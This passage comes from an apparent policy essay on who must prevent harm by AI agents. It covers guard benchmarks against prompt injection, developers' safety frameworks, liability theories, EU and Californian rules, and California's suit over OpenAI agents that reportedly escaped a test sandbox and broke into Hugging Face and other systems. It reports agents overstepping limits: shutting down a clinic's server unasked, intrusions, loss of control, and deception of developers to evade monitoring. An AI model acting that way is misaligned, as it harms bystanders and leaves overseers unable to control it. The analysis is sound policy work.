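| VANGUARD | 5.4% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 7.5% |

AgentDojo tests agents against hidden instructions, Agent-SafetyBench covers unsafe interactions and risky use of tools, and AgentLAB uses long attacks that adapt as they go. LPS-Bench tests whether an agent notices risks while planning, both with and without an adversary. The benchmarks therefore emphasise different sources of harm but don't isolate them, and part of the difference between columns comes from how hard each test is.

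The narrower defences work better on some benchmarks than on others. Sandwich Defense, which repeats the user's request after any outside text, stopped about a third of the otherwise successful attacks on AgentDojo and none on LPS-Bench. That makes sense, because repeating a request cannot help if the danger lies in the request or in the agent's plan for carrying it out. LlamaFirewall, which looks for security threats, stopped 63% on AgentDojo but only 37% on LPS-Bench.

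The general language model, Qwen3-8B, had much more even results. It removed between 56% and 62% on all four benchmarks, but it also cut the agents' performance on AgentDojo's harmless tasks from 68% to 59%. VANGUARD removed between 67% and 91% without reducing that performance.

These results favour Ngo, because VANGUARD can stop a step without first establishing whether a person or a model is at fault. But the categories still helped in building the guard, since Xiong and colleagues used the three sources to make sure that its training covered each of them. The training examples were also simulated, and the guard can't help if a criminal runs the agent without it.

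### How company safety frameworks divide the work

Developers' policies mostly treat malicious users and misaligned models as separate risks. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, listed different safeguards for each. The safeguards against malicious users were models that resist jailbreaks, monitoring of use and wider access for trusted customers. Those against a misaligned model were the model's training, oversight of its actions and system designs that prevent harmful actions. The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also treated misuse and misalignment separately.

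This division gives each team a clear problem. It also matches OpenAI's plan for preventing another Hugging Face incident. The plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, but not customer vetting, which would not have helped because the incident involved no malicious customer.

Separate tests for misuse and misalignment can miss harm that involves both, because each may be designed as if the other problem were absent. A misuse test may check only whether a criminal can get the agent to steal a file, and a misalignment test may check only what the agent does for an honest user. An agent that steals a customer list on request and also shuts down a clinic's server unasked could then harm the clinic in a way that neither test measures. To find out how often this happens, a developer would have to give agents criminal tasks in a simulated network that includes bystanders,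 and record what happens to the bystanders as well as to the target.

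## Who must prevent the harm

A test with simulated bystanders costs money and mostly protects strangers, so a developer has little commercial reason to run one. Whether anyone should require such tests depends on who has a duty to prevent harm by agents, and people often decide who has that duty when they classify the harm as misuse, accident or structural risk.

On the misuse view of the clinic case, the thief should not have sent the agent, and the developer and deployer should have kept him from using it. On the system-failure view, the developer should have trained the agent to refuse the job, or at least to leave a stranger's server running, and the deployer should have limited its powers. On the structural view, governments, makers of flawed software and organisations that are slow to repair it must prevent the harm. The table compares these duties with what each party can see and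 stop.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | Classification that puts the duty on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its own goal and instructions, but perhaps little of what the agent does overnight | The whole attack, by never starting it | Misuse |
| Developer of a hosted model | Requests and replies, unless the criminal spreads them over several accounts or companies | Single steps and whole accounts | Failure of the system; also misuse, for controlling access |
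| Developer of an open-weight model | Almost nothing after release | Only what it does before release | Failure of the system; structural, if competition hurried the release |
| Deployer | Its customers, and the tools and permissions it gives the agent | Accounts, tools and permissions | Misuse, for checking customers; failure of the system, for limiting the agent |
| Cloud and network providers | Who rents a machine and how much traffic leaves it, but rarely why | A machine or a connection | None clearly |
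| Likely victims | Their own systems and logs | Known flaws, an intruder's spread, the loss of an only copy | Structural |
| States | What companies report and investigators uncover | Crimes through punishment, and unsafe practices through rules and funding | Misuse, for punishment; structural, for rules |

Nobody in the clinic case could see the whole situation. The thief knew that an attack was coming, and the company that ran the server knew that a clinic relied on it. The developer might have seen the agent's commands without knowing either of these things.

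Cloud and network providers do not fit well into any of the three categories. They neither wanted the harm nor built the agent, yet one of them could often end an attack by disconnecting a single machine. But that machine may belong to another victim. In the case Google described, the criminal ran attacking agents from an organisation's hijacked cloud infrastructure, so disconnecting it could also have stopped the organisation's legitimate work.

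### The cheapest preventer

Many lawyers and economists think that a duty to prevent harm should fall on whoever can do so most cheaply, now known as the least cost avoider. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If a railway can stop its engines setting fire to crops by fitting a $100 screen, and the farmers would have to spend $1,000 to move their fields back from the line, the railway should fit the screen.

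In the clinic case, the thief could have prevented the harm most easily, because staying at home would have meant no loss that a court would recognize. But he was already ignoring the criminal law, so the principle only helps us choose among the other parties.

Suppose attacks like this one cost the computer company and the clinic an average of $24,000 a year, $4,000 from thefts and $20,000 from injuries. Three precautions are available. All the figures are invented.

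| Precaution | Yearly cost | Effect if the thief uses a hosted model | Effect if the thief runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer monitors accounts and bans criminals | $500 (this company's share) | Stops 60% of attacks | None |
| The clinic keeps its own copy of its medication records | $1,000 | Prevents 90% of injuries but no thefts | The same |
| The computer company installs repairs faster and separates its customers' servers | $3,000 | Stops 70% of the remaining attacks | The same |

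With a hosted model, the best combination is the developer's monitoring and the clinic's copy. Together they cost $1,500 and reduce the expected loss from $24,000 to $2,400. The computer company's work would then save another $1,680, which is less than it costs.

If the thief uses an open-weight model, the monitoring does nothing. With the clinic's copy in place, the expected loss is still $6,000, and the computer company's work would now reduce it by $4,200 at a cost of $3,000. The thief's choice of model therefore gives the computer company a duty to do that work, even though the attack is the same. The company can't know in advance which kind of model a thief will use, so it has to prepare for a mixture of both.

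The principle has an obvious fairness problem. In both versions, the clinic's copy costs little for the protection it gives, but the clinic did nothing to cause the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI, makes a similar objection. It argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. One answer is that whoever takes the precaution need not be the one who pays for it. The clinic could keep the copy, and a developer whose carelessness made it necessary could pay.

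### Defences outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most of the work of preventing misuse should happen outside the model. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) uses the example of a phishing email, which may contain only a reminder of a deadline and a request to open a link. The harmful content is on the linked page, which the model never receives. A model could reliably refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write any emails. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work better, and they work no matter who wrote the message.

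The 2025 espionage campaign supports this argument, since GTG-1002's operators got Claude's help by dividing the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. The argument is weaker for an agent that handles a whole job. The extortionist's agent had processed the stolen files, the victims' accounts and the ransom demands, so it had the context that is missing in the phishing example.

Narayanan and Kapoor did propose that anyone who hosts a model, whether closed or open, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. The host can do this at low cost because looking back over an account's hundreds of requests is much easier than judging each one as it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the least cost avoider principle in support. The duty would cover a company that rents out access to an open-weight model, but not a thief who runs one at home.

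In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, to restrictions on which models companies may release. They argue that such restrictions burden companies that make tools instead of the criminals who misuse them, and gain little time because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They want governments to fund AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and to reward people who find and report flaws in their software.

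This would help the clinic whichever model the thief used, but a government would have to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government is not known for doing this well.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They favour a broad portfolio of defences "of which alignment is only one part", and call resilience the most neglected component. That wording leaves more room for work on the model itself than the 2024 essay did, which seems right because agents now have more context. It leaves open who should bear the costs of misuse. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that developers should morally bear some of those costs, because they profit from the good uses, but that the law had no way to make them do so.

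### Strict liability for developers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks liability law could be that tool. Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, however careful they were. American law already applies this rule to activities classed as abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger.

The main attraction of liability is that nobody in government has to know how to make an agent safe. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that even the leading companies don't know this yet, and that liability makes them responsible for finding out, since they have most of the expertise. He would also require them to buy insurance. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do, and the developer could release the system only if an insurer would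 cover that amount at a price the developer could afford. An insurer has good reason to be cautious even if the developer is not. In both the interview and Harvard's notice of a February 2026 talk, Weil's framework also includes punitive damages for risks too large to insure. Because there might be no company left to sue after a real catastrophe, a company that had risked one but caused only a small harm would pay for the risk as well as the harm.

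In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) gives a reason to apply this to agents in particular. Trout argues that developers should bear more of the liability as a model becomes more autonomous, or as they come to know much more about it than operators do, because operators can then do less to limit harm. This reasoning fits an honest operator who has lost track of an agent better than it fits a thief, who may be able to stop the agent and not want to.

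Weil's own legislative proposal treats a malicious operator very differently from an innocent one. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, describes a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. Under existing law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken, which may be impossible. Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would instead require them to prove two things:

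- a human who behaved as the agent did would have committed a civil wrong
- neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended this behaviour or could reasonably have foreseen it

If they succeeded, the developer would pay. In the clinic case, the theft does not meet the second condition, because the thief intended it. For the patient's injury, the result depends on whether the thief could have foreseen that the agent would shut down a server. If he could, the developer owes nothing under the bill, and the patient can sue only the thief, who may have disappeared.

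The bill is meant to ensure that somebody is liable when an AI system wrongfully harms an innocent person. If a thief is involved, the thief is already liable, but that does little for the patient if the thief can't be found or can't pay. This arrangement also gives the developer a stronger financial reason to prevent harm when its customers are innocent than when they are criminals.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) suggests a rule without this problem. It could make the company hosting a model and the model's user "jointly and severally liable". A victim could then recover the full amount from either, so the host would have to pay if the thief vanished. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied strict liability for dangerous activities to physical injury and property damage, not to stolen data. In the clinic case, that limit would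 favour the patient, who was hurt unintentionally, over the company whose customer list the thief meant to steal.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a narrower proposal in July 2026. Its model law, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, would make frontier developers strictly liable only for catastrophes, so it would not cover an injury to one patient.

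### Negligence and other people's crimes

Holding developers strictly liable for every misuse would have odd results. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. In the second, a model makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to far more people. Ramakrishnan finds it implausible that either developer should pay merely for having released a useful product, and prefers negligence law, under which people pay only if they failed to take reasonable care.

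A victim who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage. Another person's crime does not automatically defeat the claim. Under American law, a firm can be careless because its conduct foreseeably gives someone else the chance to do wrong, as when a landlord ignores a broken lock and a burglar comes in.

Courts are wary of extending this to ordinary businesses. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law that Ramakrishnan quotes, notes that a seller of cars or guns can foresee that some buyers will misuse them. Judges therefore first decide, as a matter of public policy, whether such a business has any duty, and they have held that car dealers don't have to check whether customers have a driving licence. A developer whose model taught the thief to program resembles the car dealer,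 while one that ignored several alerts about the thief's account is closer to the landlord.

Two obstacles would remain. Negligence law mainly protects people against physical injury and damage to property, so the patient would have a better claim than the company that lost its customer list. Weil adds that courts take a rather narrow view of care. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects them to ask whether a developer used established safety methods, not whether it should have built such a capable agent.

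Ramakrishnan would change the law on both points. Courts would compensate some financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. They would also let a jury hear a case without proof of a particular missing precaution if the model's behaviour closely resembled a deliberate wrong or a crime. This second change might allow a case against the developer even when the operator was malicious, because an agent that knowingly writes a ransom note for a criminal behaves like an accomplice. It would probably not allow one if a thief had deceived the agent with a forged contract, since a person deceived in the same way would be innocent.

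Deciding whether an agent acted "knowingly" is difficult, and Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two Yale law professors, proposed a test that avoids the question. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argued that AI programs lack intentions as humans have them, so a rule that depends on intention could let the people behind a program escape liability. They would judge a program's conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and organisations that design, deploy and use it to those standards. In the clinic case, a court would ask whether a careful person would have switched off the server without finding out who depended on it, and nobody would need to study the agent's reasoning. This is a good way to establish that something went wrong, but it doesn't by itself divide liability between the thief, the deployer and the developer.

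### European and Californian rules

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers before any harm occurs. Those with the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply and names four risks that every developer who signs its safety chapter must examine. One is cyber offence, which covers models that enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks. Another is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. (The other two concern weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation.)

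The code therefore treats something like misuse and misalignment as separate risks but makes the same company responsible for both. Its reporting deadlines depend on the harm, not on anyone's motive. A developer has five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days for serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure.

The Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. Its application to the Hugging Face intrusion is therefore doubtful, because OpenAI was testing a combination of models that included an unreleased one. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) see a wider gap in Europe, where cybersecurity rules assume human adversaries and operators whom investigators can identify. They describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents on which about 17,000 people controlled some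 1.5 million accounts. They also report that a US export-control directive in the summer of 2026 required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled them for every customer. A state can evidently stop access to a hosted model very quickly, but here honest users lost access too.

California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines four kinds:

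- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth kind excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

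OpenAI did not have to report the July escape under this law, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody was killed or injured, the damage was far from catastrophic, and KQED reads the law's exclusion for evaluations as covering OpenAI's test. That reading is arguable, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not to get agents to deceive OpenAI. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have had to show that the agents deceived the company and that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

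Even a reportable incident may stay out of public view, because the developer has to tell only the state. KQED contrasts this with California's rules on data breaches, which require hacked companies to disclose them. If a developer's agents leak a company's customer records, the company may therefore have to disclose the leak publicly even though the developer may not have to. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but the work unfinished.

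### California's suit against OpenAI

California relied on older and more general laws when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The state had begun investigating in September, a month after a coalition of 15 states, including Pennsylvania, demanded transparency from the company.

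The complaint claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading customers and the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. The attorney general dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also describes intrusions by OpenAI's agents elsewhere, including into foreign government databases of health information.

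According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports the allegation that the company publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the rest, so it is hard to tell how many resembled the Hugging Face intrusion and how many were minor.

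OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. As Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Pusateri said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with the attorney general. In early December the case was still at its opening stage, with no reported ruling.

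Pusateri may be right that the weakness is widespread. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). That supports the structural view and is a reason for rules that bind every laboratory, but it is a weaker defence against the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

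The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged violations, return improperly obtained money and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted every customer OpenAI had misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than a $400,000 penalty.

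The suit may also discourage developers from looking for new risks and disclosing them. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability has this effect, although society depends on developers to do both. A rival that reads the complaint could conclude that it is safer to count fewer incidents. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor noticed in 2024 that a developer that tests how far criminals could get with its model may have to admit that it is knowingly selling a hacking tool. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate risks properly.

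### If a criminal had ordered the July attack

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately carried out the same intrusion, people would probably call it cyber-espionage, and that indictments or sanctions would eventually follow. The table shows what else would change if a criminal customer of OpenAI had ordered the intrusion.

| Rule | The July test | The same attack, ordered by a criminal customer |
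|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Nobody ordered the intrusion, so guilt would be hard to prove | The customer is guilty |
| EU code of practice | Mainly loss of control, if the code applies to the test | Mainly cyber offence, with the same duty to report a serious breach |
| California's SB 53 | Probably no duty to report | Probably no duty to report |
| Rhode Island's bill | OpenAI was both developer and user, so no other user's intent could shield it | OpenAI is not liable under the bill, because the customer intended the attack |
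| Negligence | Whether OpenAI took reasonable care over its own test | Also whether OpenAI had a duty to guard against a customer's crime |
| California's two claims | As filed | The claim about misleading statements could survive, but the nuisance claim would be harder to prove |

OpenAI's practical duties would shift from containing its agents to checking customers, watching their accounts and banning criminals. Hugging Face's would hardly change.

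Because the patient suffered a bodily injury, SB 53 would require the developer of a hosted model to report the clinic case if it counted as a loss of control. The agent might seem to have been out of control, since it shut down a server on its own initiative. But it was still working on the thief's task, and the developer could perhaps have stopped it at any time by closing the account. Whether the state learned of the injury could depend on which description the developer chose.

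### Duties before an open-weight release

The developer of an open-weight model has to take precautions before release, because it cannot close a user's account afterwards. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but criminals can remove the refusals with further training. It can withhold the model, but that protects people only until somebody else publishes a similar one. Or it can try to keep dangerous skills out of the model.

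In October 2026 The Next Web reported, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The filtering doubled the share of the test that the model failed, but it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33%.

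This may be partly because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot's customers want. Filtering might work better for knowledge that few honest users need. It should also be harder to reverse than refusal training, since a criminal would have to find material covering what was filtered out and train the model on it.

A score of 81% still leaves a thief with a capable tool. Rescorla (2026) concludes that preventing sophisticated users from misusing models is not practical. If so, a duty to filter training data can make such attacks somewhat harder, but the computer company would still need to install its repairs, and the clinic to have its own copy of the records.
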